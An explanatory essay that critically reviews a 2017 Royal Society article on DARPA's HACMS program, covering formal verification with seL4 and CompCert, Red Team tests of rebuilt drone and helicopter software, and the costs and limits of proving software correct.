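# Fisher, Launchbury and Richards's 2017 Royal Society article on DARPA's HACMS program

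## The article and the ideas it relies on

*The HACMS program: using formal methods to eliminate exploitable bugs*, by Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, appeared in September 2017 in the themed issue "Verified trustworthy software systems" of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. HACMS stands for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, a program of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The program's researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking software and hardware. Fisher and colleagues mainly describe the work on a quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter, and report that professional attackers failed to take over the rebuilt aircraft. The similarly titled *Using formal methods to enable more secure vehicles: DARPA's HACMS program* (2014) is the abstract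 of a conference keynote Fisher gave when the program was less than half done.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards ask whether proofs can remove the programming mistakes that attackers exploit. One such mistake was Heartbleed, a missing check in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. It let attackers copy secret keys from other people's computers without leaving a trace. Cars have similar flaws. The security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage took control of one with a doctored song, which played normally on a PC but overran a region of memory in the car's CD player. Fisher and colleagues consider only errors like these, in a program's implementation. They set aside weak passwords, untrustworthy users, faulty hardware and many other sources of insecurity, so attackers would still have other ways in even if proofs removed every implementation error.

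The themed issue grew out of a Royal Society meeting of verification researchers, security experts, engineers and government staff. Philippa Gardner writes in the preface, *Verified Trustworthy Software Systems*, that the aim is to reach a general audience interested in verification, which helps explain why the article contains so little mathematics.

All three authors had managed HACMS, according to *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA "Game Changer" Award*, by the software company Galois. Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, conceived the program, persuaded DARPA to fund it and ran its first half, as Fisher (2021) recounts in *Serving as a DARPA PM*. Launchbury founded Galois, one of the program's main contractors, and returned there in 2017, according to the company's profile *John Launchbury*. Launchbury also co-wrote *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs* (Hickey, Pike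 and colleagues, 2014), the paper on Ivory, the restricted programming language in which Galois rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. Richards had led a formal methods team at an aerospace and defense company for more than a decade, according to the slides *Foundational and Translational Research and Development* (Richards, 2020). The article is therefore an account of HACMS by people who knew the work from the inside and had a stake in it.

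### What a proof about a program establishes

A proof about software needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. Given 7, 3, 5, the program should return 3, 5, 7. A programmer might specify that each number in the output must be no larger than the one after it. But a program that always returns 1, 2 also meets this specification, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input.

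With that requirement added, a sorting program that meets the specification for every possible list has functional correctness. Establishing this takes a proof, since nobody can test every list. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so a proof that the useless program met the first, careless version would also have been valid.

Memory safety is a weaker property, which requires only that a program never read or write memory it should not. Suppose the sorting program keeps its three numbers in three neighboring slots of memory, and a counting error makes it write to a fourth. This is a buffer overflow. If the fourth slot holds the address of the next instruction to run, an attacker who chooses the number written there can choose what the computer does next. The program that always returns 1, 2 can be memory-safe and still be useless for sorting. But a proof of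 functional correctness normally implies memory safety. The seL4 project says in *What the Proof Implies* that this is true of its own software if the proof's assumptions hold.

Formal methods differ in how much they can establish and how much work they take. Fisher and colleagues sketch this trade-off as a graph, with effort along the bottom and strength of guarantee up the side. Type systems sit at the low end of both. These are rules, built into a programming language, about which kinds of value may go where, and the compiler applies them automatically to any amount of code. A suitable type system can reject a program that might ask for the eleventh slot of a ten-slot list. Other methods lie in between:

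- Model checkers search the states that a system, or a model of it, can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated rule.
- Sound static analyzers examine code without running it and miss no error of the kind they look for, usually at the price of some false alarms.
- Verified runtime monitors watch a program while it runs and step in if it misbehaves.
- Automatic theorem provers search for a proof by themselves once someone has written down what to prove.

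Proof assistants, such as Isabelle/HOL and Coq, are at the far end. People write proofs in them that a computer checks, and researchers can use them to establish full functional correctness. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit at programs of around 100,000 lines and thought the work needed PhD-level expertise.

They call the graph "notional", and real projects fit it only loosely. Fisher's slides for prospective contractors, in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), list 30,000 lines of Microsoft device drivers under model checking and 9,000 lines of C under proof assistants. The two examples under automatic theorem provers are only 1,000 and 1,500 lines long, though these tools should be easier to scale than proof assistants.

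### seL4 and CompCert

Those 9,000 lines of C were seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. It controls which program can use which memory and which programs can exchange messages, so a flaw in it endangers everything else on the computer. In 2009, a team at the Australian research institute NICTA, later Data61, used Isabelle/HOL to prove that seL4 is functionally correct, meaning that its C code behaves only in ways its specification allows.

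The later proofs matter at least as much for the security of a vehicle. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes them. When a computer runs untrusted camera software next to the software that passes commands to the motors, a suitable configuration of seL4 ensures that the camera software can never gain more rights than the access policy gives it (authority confinement). The camera software also cannot alter data that the policy puts off limits (integrity) or learn anything about the other software without permission (confidentiality). The confidentiality proof leaves out timing channels, through which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. A further proof extends the results from the C code to the machine code on one processor architecture, ARMv7, so users of that architecture need not trust the compiler.

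A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and a bug in it can introduce errors into a program whose source is flawless. CompCert, a C compiler, addresses this problem. Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute INRIA, wrote it in the proof assistant Coq and proved that the assembly code it generates keeps the meaning of the C source. Fisher and colleagues overstate this result in their abstract when they credit the proof with "ensuring the absence of exploitable bugs in the compiler". The original proof did not cover the compiler's front end, which reads in the source code, and it assumed that its model of the hardware was correct. Testers later found bugs in both the front end and the hardware model, as Fisher and colleagues report later in the article.

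Fisher recalls that conventional wisdom at the time held that formal methods were good only for toy problems. seL4 and CompCert were the best available counterexamples because both were practical software, and Fisher and colleagues call their existence "crucial" to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. The 2012 slides cite a 2006 paper for CompCert and the 2009 paper for seL4. seL4's integrity proof dates from 2011, but its confidentiality proof and the proof about its machine code came only in 2013, after HACMS had begun, so DARPA was counting partly on results that the seL4 team had yet to produce.

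### Four reasons to try again

DARPA's decision to use formal methods needed some defense, because they had disappointed before. Researchers had hoped since the 1970s to write programs together with proofs of their correctness, but many computer scientists lost interest around 1980. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, conceded in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problem the research was meant to solve, as Quanta Magazine recounts. Fisher and colleagues give four reasons why formal methods deserved another look.

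Better hardware is the simplest reason formal methods became more practical. Many of these methods search enormous spaces of possibilities, and from 1970 to 2000 the number of transistors on a chip and processor speed grew exponentially.

Automation also improved, above all in programs called SAT solvers. SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each of its variables. "A or B, but not both" is satisfiable because it is true when A is true and B is false. To check software, a tool can represent each relevant bit of memory as a variable and build a formula that is true exactly when the program does something forbidden, such as writing past the end of a list. A satisfying choice then reveals a bug, and if the solver proves that none exists, the bug cannot occur within the part of the program's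 behavior that the formula describes. No known method is fast on every formula, but good solvers are fast on many that come up in practice.

To show how much solvers had improved, Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment in which Daniel Le Berre and others ran the winning solvers of 2002 to 2011 on one machine, using the same set of problems from 2009. At 80 solved problems, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds and the best of 2011 took 40. Fisher and colleagues call this "an improvement of two orders of magnitude", but that is an arithmetical slip, since going from 1,000 seconds to 40 is a 25-fold gain, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. Fisher's 2012 slides include the same comparison without the phrase.

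Fisher, Launchbury and Richards also seem to have misread the seconds as the total time a solver needed for all 80 problems. The caption in their source, Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues (2012), *The International SAT Solver Competitions*, describes the number of problems solved "within a specific amount of time", and the time axis ends at 1,200 seconds, the 20-minute timeout. That fits a time limit for each problem much better than a running total. On this reading, the 2002 solver could solve 80 of the problems if it had 1,000 seconds for each, and the 2011 solver could do so with 40 seconds for each. The ratio is still 25, but it compares time limits, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the later solver was overall.

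None of this undermines the argument that solvers had become much better. They all ran on the same machine, so the gain came from better algorithms, not faster chips. Later evidence also supports this. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019.

| | Best old solver (1996–2003) | Best new solver (2016–2019) |
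|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 solved | 106 solved |
| 2019 computer | 93 solved | 195 solved |

Two decades of better algorithms helped slightly more than two decades of better hardware, and the two together helped far more than either alone. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers might give different results.

The tools had also matured. Earlier researchers often had to invent a tool before they could prove anything. By 2017, people could work productively with many robust, documented tools that others had invented, including Coq, Isabelle and the solver Z3.

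The last reason, which Fisher and colleagues call "more subjective", is that critical systems had become so complex that their builders needed better tools. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, for instance, had turned to model checking because testing did not catch subtle design errors. People are bad at reasoning about one-in-a-million events, and in a system of Amazon's size such events happen every second. While the other reasons explain why verification had become feasible, this one explains why anyone would want it, which Hoare had found missing in 1995. Quanta Magazine strengthens the case by pointing out that once computers are connected to the internet, a bug that used to cause an occasional crash can give a stranger control.

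### The design of the program

HACMS was meant to test the idea on real vehicles. It ran for four and a half years and cost $80 million by Fisher's figure, or $70 million by Gardner's. The researchers worked with pairs of vehicles. In each pair, one was an open-source experimental vehicle that everyone on the program could study and modify, and the other was a "transition" vehicle, proprietary or otherwise restricted, that only researchers with ties to its maker could work on. Researchers developed their tools on the open vehicle, and the maker's engineers then applied them to the restricted one. The program's Air Team had an open-source quadcopter, which became the SMACCMCopter, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

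HACMS did not set out to verify everything on board. In 2012 slides, Fisher advised bidders that a high-assurance version of a key part of a complex vehicle would be more persuasive than a complete but simple vehicle. In the preface, Gardner credits the program with "fully verified system software stacks", but Klein and colleagues, who built seL4 and worked on HACMS, write that much of the vehicles' software had no such mathematical basis.

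Under the program's threat model, meaning its assumptions about what an attacker can do, attackers had complete knowledge of the system, including its design process, architecture and all its source code, so the defense could not depend on secrecy. They had no physical access to the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that a remote attacker can strike many vehicles at once over a wide area, while physical attacks on that scale take far more resources. To keep the program manageable, they also assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so a flaw in a processor was outside the scope of both the proofs and the tests.

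A Red Team of professional penetration testers first had six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles to establish how insecure they were. Three 18-month phases followed. At the end of each, the researchers handed over working vehicles, and the Red Team assessed whether the vehicles still did their job and how hard they were to attack. The security test again lasted six weeks in the two phases for which Fisher and colleagues give its length. Such tests are a useful check on proofs because an attacker can stumble on a false assumption that the people who wrote the proof never questioned, but the testers' time and skill limit what they can find.

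The 2012 slides define a successful attack broadly, as one that injects arbitrary code, makes sensors deliver false values or prevents users from achieving their mission's aim. If the outer defenses failed, the Red Team could communicate directly with the control systems, but it was to concentrate on the components that HACMS researchers had built.

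## How the aircraft were rebuilt and what the attackers found

Draper Laboratory, a not-for-profit engineering company, led the Red Team. Assured Information Security, a penetration testing firm, did most of the hacking, and Oxford University contributed expertise in formal methods, according to Draper's final report for the team, *The Fracture Project* (2017). By February 2013 the attackers had taken control of all the original research vehicles, according to *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4.

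The quadcopter was easy to take over. Fisher and colleagues describe how the attackers connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer had worried more about making sure someone could always control it than about who that person was.

The attackers broke into the helicopter in less than an hour. They got in through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, the Air Team's account of its work. They could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked, Klein and colleagues write. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to such attacks, according to a later case study, DARPA's *HACMS*.

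### Phase 1: three proofs about the quadcopter

The original quadcopter ran one large program with no security. The Air Team gave it a slightly more powerful processor and eChronos, a small operating system that schedules urgent tasks to run on time. Galois rewrote much of the remaining software in Ivory, including the code for flight control and communication with the ground. The resulting SMACCMCopter had about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call "high-assurance code". It could do almost everything the original could, though navigation between GPS waypoints was about 80% complete.

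The Air Team proved three properties of the new system. One was memory safety, which does not guarantee that the software flies the aircraft properly.

The team also proved that the SMACCMCopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks authentication, which is evidence that the sender has the right credentials. Cofer and colleagues argued for a closely related claim, that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. They split the claim into two parts, that the encryption works and that every command passes through the decryption component before the aircraft acts on it. A tool called Resolute checks the second part by tracing messages through a model of the software's architecture. This tracing cannot establish that the encryption is sound, and Klein and colleagues assume in their own analysis that the cryptography is strong and correctly implemented.

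Even perfect encryption does not by itself prevent a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. Draper's analysts found such an attack on an early version of the quadcopter's communication software while preparing a formal model of the software. They then showed that their automated tools could find the attack too.

A legitimate sender can also give a destructive order. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what the authorized user of a military aircraft may do with it. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, treat it as a gap in the HACMS defenses, since a disgruntled employee or an intruder at the ground station could exploit it. Their example is ArduPilot, a popular autopilot, which would open a drone's parachute during a climb although its documentation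 rules this out.

The last property was that the motor controller would eventually act on any authenticated, well-formed message that reached the quadcopter. The property set no deadline and did not cover messages that never arrived. An attacker can always jam the radio or flood the receiver, so the Air Team settled for software that detects flooding and responds in a way that suits the mission.

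The Red Team received the SMACCMCopter after 16 months of work on it, and six weeks later had found no way to hack in. A penetration testing expert at DARPA, which funded the program, said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". The helicopter had changed much less by then. Its mission software still ran on Linux, but with seL4 underneath.

### Phase 2: attackers already on board

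The Air Team next made the quadcopter more like the helicopter by dividing its work between two computers. A flight computer kept it stable, and a mission computer communicated with the ground and directed the route. The team also deliberately added an insecure camera application running on Linux, because real aircraft will nearly always carry some unverified software.

McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, describes how the Red Team used this camera to take over an unprotected version of the quadcopter. The attackers entered the camera software over Wi-Fi, used a memory error to reach the aircraft's encryption keys, and replaced the keys with their own. The quadcopter then accepted commands from their ground station instead of its owner's.

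On the rebuilt mission computer, seL4 kept Linux and the camera in a separate partition. Only one component, outside that partition, held the keys, and only that component could pass commands toward the flight computer. The camera software could send it messages but could not access its memory.

To test this, the program gave the Red Team root access (full administrator rights) to the Linux partition, as if the attackers had already hacked the camera. After six weeks, they reported that they could not break into the vehicles remotely, get out of the partition, or disrupt the vehicles' operation in any way. They also launched an all-out attack from the partition while the quadcopter was in the air, which destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight-critical functions.

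This is the strongest security result in the article, because the attackers started with access they would normally have had to gain first. DARPA makes a stronger claim, that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. seL4's proofs cover the kernel's part in this, but Klein and colleagues acknowledge that other steps in the security argument were unproved. For example, the proof about the program that sets up the partitions at startup applied to a precise model of that program and not yet to its code. They had no overall proof that the system was secure. The test therefore gave some evidence that the unproved steps held as well.

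Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter's mission computer in a similar way. They rewrote part of its software in Ivory and added components that authenticate messages and determine what each ground station may control. The helicopter flew with seL4 in July 2015, and Fisher and colleagues say its flight tests took place 18 months ahead of schedule. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

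### Phase 3: geofences and sabotage

In the final phase, both aircraft got a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software when the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. It is meant to limit the damage from a successful attack or an undiscovered bug. Fisher and colleagues report that the helicopter's geofence was proved functionally correct, as was the software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. The engineers also turned to the helicopter's flight computer and rewrote the outer loops of its control software in Ivory.

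In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew itself around the nearby hills while under two cyberattacks. One used rogue camera software, standing in for a camera tampered with before delivery, and was designed to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated forbidden airspace. The other used a virus on a USB device of the kind a maintenance worker might plug in. On the old software, the virus spread from the program that records flight data to the one that controls the camera, and made the camera stow itself. The helicopter can use the camera for guidance, so it had to abort its mission. On the rebuilt helicopter, the virus stayed inside the data recorder's partition, and the rogue camera software could not divert the flight.

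Fisher and colleagues say that this kind of demonstration shows protection against malicious insiders. That is true of a mechanic with an infected USB stick, but the partitions do nothing to stop an operator with valid credentials.

DARPA's account of the flight is more dramatic than the engineers'. DARPA writes that two test pilots were at the controls and that the team was confident enough to risk their lives. The engineers, Klein and colleagues, mention one safety pilot, who never touched the controls. The safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions and take over, so even a successful attack on those functions would not necessarily have been fatal. DARPA also writes that the Red Team "repeated that experiment", meaning its original remote takeover, but both attacks the engineers describe began on board.

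The flight showed that the partitions could contain two prepared attacks on a real aircraft, but it did not test what attackers would find if they were free to look for weaknesses. Fisher and colleagues report the results of such searches for Phases 1 and 2, but only the demonstration for Phase 3.

### What "high-assurance" meant

DARPA's case study says that the Blue Team, the program's defenders, rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods". A reader could easily take this to mean that someone had proved 80,000 lines correct. For most of the code the formal method was Ivory, whose rules exclude memory errors and most of the other unpredictable behavior that C allows. Klein and colleagues say plainly that this gives assurance of robustness and not, without further work, of functional correctness. The final aircraft contained a mixture:

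| Part | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4, on both mission computers | Proofs of functional correctness and isolation |
| Helicopter's geofence and ground detection | Functional correctness, according to Fisher and colleagues |
| Flight and communication code in Ivory | Memory safety |
| eChronos, on the quadcopter's flight computer | Model checking of some properties of its code |
| VxWorks, on the helicopter's flight computer | No formal verification |
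| Linux and the camera software | None, but confined to a partition |

The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because its hardware left the engineers no alternative. Cofer and colleagues call this "not optimal" but acceptable, because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer, which ran seL4. The helicopter's safety therefore depended on the mission computer passing on only proper commands. Cofer and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the tool that assembled the final software for both aircraft was not formally verified. Fisher and colleagues mention neither this nor VxWorks.

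Darren Cofer nevertheless made a much broader claim at a briefing that McKenna reported in August 2017. Cofer said there were "proofs of correctness" that the systems the team had built contained no exploitable vulnerabilities. The Red Team's final report, published the following month, does not support this.

### The Red Team's final report

Draper Laboratory reported that the attackers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation between partitions in the final verified components. The program had set out to eliminate these kinds of error. Draper added that the vehicles, though only research prototypes, resisted most forms of attack to a degree "rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

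But vulnerabilities remained, some of them because specifications did not match what people wanted. The attackers got an aircraft, which Draper does not name, to violate its geofence. They could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. As with the careless specification for the sorting program, a proof does not protect against such mistakes. If a geofence's specification required only that every waypoint lie inside the permitted area, software that met it could still let an aircraft cut across a forbidden corner between waypoints.

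Other weaknesses came from misuse of the tools. Non-experts could not always tell what a tool was meant to verify, so they might overestimate its guarantees and build an insecure system.

The Red Team's worst findings concerned communications. For nearly every critical vulnerability it had found in the original vehicles' communications, it found a corresponding one in the final vehicles. Draper calls this unsurprising, because the program had decided early to exclude many aspects of communications security from its scope. It does not blame the tools, since nobody had claimed they provided proven cryptographic protection. However, the program's scope would not limit a real attacker, and radio is the obvious way to reach an aircraft from a distance.

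The article contains none of this. Timing may be part of the reason, since the article appeared on September 4, 2017, and the Air Force cleared Draper's report for public release on September 12. But the Red Team's contract had ended in May, and the report's sponsor was the program that Richards, Launchbury and Fisher had managed.

### Squaring the accounts

Fisher and colleagues write that the Red Team was "unable to break into the vehicle remotely" in Phase 2. Draper assessed the final ground and air vehicles and counted weaknesses of every kind, not only successful break-ins, so both accounts can be correct. Draper did not specify in its public report which vehicles had the communications flaws or how much an attacker could have done with them, leaving those details to separate assessments.

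In May 2016, Avionics Magazine's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* reported that the attackers had so far broken into nothing that HACMS had developed. According to Draper, though, the tests at the end of each phase and regular contact between the teams revealed "many additional vulnerabilities", which the defenders then removed. Both accounts can be true, because a vulnerability need not lead to a takeover. Draper's account does mean that the final vehicles owed some of their security to ordinary testing and repair.

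Cofer and colleagues' statement that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the "re-engineered portions of either aircraft" is harder to defend. They had rebuilt communication functions on both aircraft, and the geofences were also new. The communications flaws might all have been on ground vehicles, or the engineers might not have counted out-of-scope problems, but neither would explain the geofence violation, which Draper says occurred on an air platform. The statement is probably true if "vulnerabilities" means errors such as buffer overflows, but misleading if it means anything an attacker could use.

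Cofer and colleagues also quote the Red Team selectively. They end their account of its conclusions with two sentences of praise that also appear in Draper's public report, but they do not mention the remaining problems, which the report discusses in its next paragraph.

DARPA's case study makes a stronger claim than any of the engineers' papers: "To this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked." Nothing in Draper's report contradicts this if it means that nobody has publicly taken over a rebuilt aircraft. But in 2012 the program also counted an attack as successful if it stopped users from achieving their mission's aim. By that standard, driving a ground vehicle into an obstacle seems to count as a successful attack.

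As further evidence, DARPA cites a challenge at the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2021. According to the organizers' program, Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, visitors got Wi-Fi access to an isolated virtual machine on the SMACCMCopter's mission computer and had to break out and read or overwrite the keys that protected its telemetry. The quadcopter was switched on but could not fly. Richards told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded, and the magazine's article, *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, called the software "unhackable". The seL4 project's announcement, *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* (Gernot, 2021), said that the kernel had beaten "the assembled hacker elite".

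This was the first challenge that DARPA opened to anyone, so it brought in people with no connection to the program. Otherwise it was an easier version of the Phase 2 test. The workshops ran for six hours a day over two days, while the Red Team had six weeks. Visitors had to escape from a partition, so the challenge tested the isolation that Draper had already found sound. It did not test the geofence or the security of the radio link to the ground station.

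Few people have had a reason to attack SMACCMPilot, the quadcopter's autopilot software, since then because, as Amorim and colleagues note, it never came into widespread use. Its clean record is therefore little evidence of how it would fare against determined attackers in the field.

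## What verification costs and what stands in its way

Fisher and colleagues do not give the cost of rebuilding either aircraft, but their table of eight verified programs lists the labor each one took and how fast it ran. The version below adds the number of lines of proof per line of code for the programs where they count the two separately. A person-year is one person's work for one year.

| System | Code and proof (lines) | Proof per line of code | Person-years | Speed |
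|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (microkernel) | 10,000 + 480,000 | 48 | 13 | 227 cycles per message; unverified rival 206 |
| CompCert (C compiler) | 42,000 together | – | 3 | Output 12% slower than gcc's at its second optimization level |
| FSCQ (file system) | 24,000 together | – | under 5 | 80% of the xv6 file system |
| certiKOS (hypervisor) | 2,000 + 18,500 | 9 | 1 | Less than 2× slowdown on most tests |
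| SHA-256/HMAC (cryptography) | 407 + 14,400 | 35 | not given | Same as an old OpenSSL |
| RockSalt (checker for untrusted browser code) | 100 + 10,000 | 100 | under 2 | Faster than Google's checker |
| Nucleus (garbage collector) | 6,000 together | – | 0.75 | "Competitive" |
| Quark (web browser) | 5,500 together | – | 0.5 | 24% overhead |

Fisher and colleagues call seL4 "something of an outlier" because the other systems had lower overheads, though that depends on the measure. seL4 needed more proof per line of code than certiKOS or the cryptographic code, but only half as much as RockSalt. Measured by total lines of code and proof per person-year, seL4 looks like the most productive project in the table, at about 38,000 against CompCert's 14,000.

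That last result is suspicious because the numbers in the seL4 row cover different pieces of work. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, counted 2.2 person-years for building the kernel and 20.5 for proving it correct. Nine of the 20.5 went into general tools and proof libraries. Fisher and colleagues mention those nine in their text but leave them out of the table. The 480,000 lines include too much, because they cover all the seL4 proofs and specifications as of 2014, after the team had added proofs about security and machine code. According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues in the same themed issue as Fisher's article, the first proof of functional correctness came to about 200,000 lines.

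seL4 does not look unusual when the figures compared cover the same stage of the project. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists 8,700 lines of C for seL4 in 2009, which works out to 23 lines of proof per line of code, fewer than the cryptographic code needed. A count that includes the later proofs should also include the later labor, which brings the total to 31.2 person-years, according to *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, a 2026 survey of 32 verified systems by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues.

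seL4 still took far more work than CompCert, and Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. A compiler's correctness is easy to state: the program that comes out must behave as the program that went in allows. Nobody can state what a correct microkernel does so briefly. CompCert also works in more than ten independent passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend on one another.

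The seL4 team's records support the point about interdependence. The team had to prove more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One invariant is that if object A refers to object B, the kernel can trace B back to A. Otherwise, the kernel might delete B and leave A referring to something that no longer exists. Proving such invariants took 80% of the labor in the larger of the proof's two main stages.

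Only part of the cost of the work on the aircraft is public. Pike (2016), in *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design*, recalls that a team of three Galois engineers had 18 months to produce the first working release of the quadcopter's autopilot, or about 4.5 person-years. In that time they also designed new programming languages and wrote device drivers and encrypted communications. This took much less effort than seL4, but Ivory gave most of the code only memory safety, and the figure omits the work of the other HACMS teams. The budget for the whole program was $70 million or $80 million, which also paid for ground vehicles and research on reusable tools. A manufacturer could not estimate from either figure what it would cost to treat a second helicopter the same way.

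### The price of a line

In 2014, Klein and colleagues on the seL4 team calculated that the full 22.7 person-years spent on their kernel cost $362 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in total. They expected that a team that already had the tools could do the same for a new kernel in eight person-years, at $127 per line.

They compared seL4's cost of $362 a line with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security evaluation scheme. By that rule, a conventional process would have cost $8.7 million for seL4 and given less assurance, according to Trustworthy Systems. But the two figures don't cover quite the same costs. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team attributes a $1,000 figure to Green Hills, a company with its own high-assurance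 microkernel. Green Hills' estimate included evaluation and certification, while the $362 covers building the kernel and proving it correct, but not evaluation or certification. Heiser also writes that seL4's "less than $400" excludes one-off spending on tools, although the $362 includes it.

Ordinary software is cheaper than either. Heiser thought seL4 cost two to three times as much as a well-engineered kernel without proofs, while Klein and colleagues put it at about five times in their 2017 article. The two estimates seem to differ mainly in what they count. Excluding work on the tools, seL4 took 2.3 times as much effort as Pistachio, an earlier microkernel that took about six person-years. Including that work, it took 5.7 times the four person-years that a standard cost model predicts for a kernel of its size.

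### How effort grows with size

These costs are for a program of about 10,000 lines, and the cost per line probably rises for larger ones. Klein and colleagues looked in the seL4 records for ways to estimate the cost of a proof in advance. They found that the size of the specification grew in proportion to the size of the code, and labor in proportion to the length of the proof. But the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it established. These results suggest that a specification twice as large takes about four times as much work to prove.

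The researchers measured the specifications of whole kernel functions in one study and the statements of individual lemmas in another, and they acknowledge that someone still has to show that the two sizes are correlated. In most cases, the square law was much weaker until they discounted every definition that a lemma mentioned but its proof never used. A manager cannot know exactly which definitions those are until the proof is written. A later study of about 200 entries in an archive of Isabelle proofs found that the law fitted only about 50 of them well, though proofs about software were prominent among those. Klein and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone can build a predictive model from these findings.

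*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay for funders of security work, nevertheless extends the law to the size of the code. If seL4's 10,000 lines took 20 person-years, 100,000 lines would take 2,000. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take more than 100 million person-years even if seL4 had needed only eight. That last figure is not a realistic estimate, because it extrapolates from a single data point to a program 4,000 times larger. It also assumes that all parts of a large program are interdependent. Ten independent components of seL4's size would take ten times the work, not a hundred. Even a much milder version of the law explains why HACMS put Linux in a partition and did not try to prove it correct.

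### Experts, speed and deadlines

Effort is one of five obstacles in the article, and a shortage of experts is another. A 2006 study put the number of formal methods experts in the world below 5,000. Fisher and colleagues hoped that new university courses would help. Huang and colleagues found that training had not been an obstacle in the projects they surveyed. The engineers who built iFACTS, a British air-traffic control system, had one week of training. But the iFACTS tools proved almost 99% of some 153,000 conditions automatically, whereas seL4's proofs were written by hand. Most of the surveyed projects relied on researchers for support, and seven teams thought an average developer would struggle with their methods. The shortage seems to be of people who can use a proof assistant, or who can set up a project so that others don't need to use one.

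Verified software also tends to be slower. seL4 needs 227 processor cycles to pass a message from one program to another, about 10% more than the 206 needed by OKL4, a related but unverified kernel. Code compiled with CompCert runs about twice as fast as code compiled with the common compiler gcc with optimizations turned off, but 7% slower than code compiled at gcc's first level of optimization and 12% slower than at the second. Fisher and colleagues explain that programmers gain speed by adding shortcuts for common cases, and each shortcut needs its own proof. Verification teams therefore stop adding shortcuts when the program is fast enough.

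Some of the speed that code appears to lose through verification was only possible because the unverified code was wrong. Klein and colleagues first measured seL4's message shortcut at 224 cycles, before verifying it. The proof exposed a few defects in rare cases, and the checks that fixed them raised the count to 259. Further tuning brought it down to 227. The team's best unverified version takes 188, and they see no fundamental reason why they could not verify it too.

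Deadlines are harder to overcome. Fisher and colleagues expect that full proofs will probably always be too expensive for businesses such as web entertainment, where being first matters more than being correct. They point to Infer, Facebook's static analyzer, as a less expensive alternative. Infer took four hours to examine all of the company's Android and iOS code but less than ten minutes to examine a single change, so Facebook could run it on every change and require programmers to address its findings before the change went in. To achieve this speed, Infer checked only for null pointer errors and resource leaks. Facebook did not oversell such tools; Gardner, in *Verified Trustworthy Software Systems*, quotes the company as saying "this journey is 1% finished".

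### False assumptions

The remaining obstacle is that a valid proof may not apply because one of its assumptions is false. Fisher and colleagues cite Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated programs. In 2011 its developers reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including bugs in the unverified front end and hardware model of the CompCert compiler.

CompCert's test results are encouraging evidence about proofs. Testers spent about six years of processor time trying to make the compiler produce wrong code. They found no wrong-code bugs in its middle stages, which the proof covered, but they found such bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. Leroy's team later fixed and verified CompCert's front end.

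Many verified systems have similar gaps. Huang and colleagues report that 22 of the teams they studied depended on unverified elements. One of the systems, CoCon, manages submissions to academic conferences and has a proof that it keeps papers and reviews confidential. At its second conference, users found a bug that could have exposed private information. The bug was in the web interface, which the proof did not cover.

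### Liability

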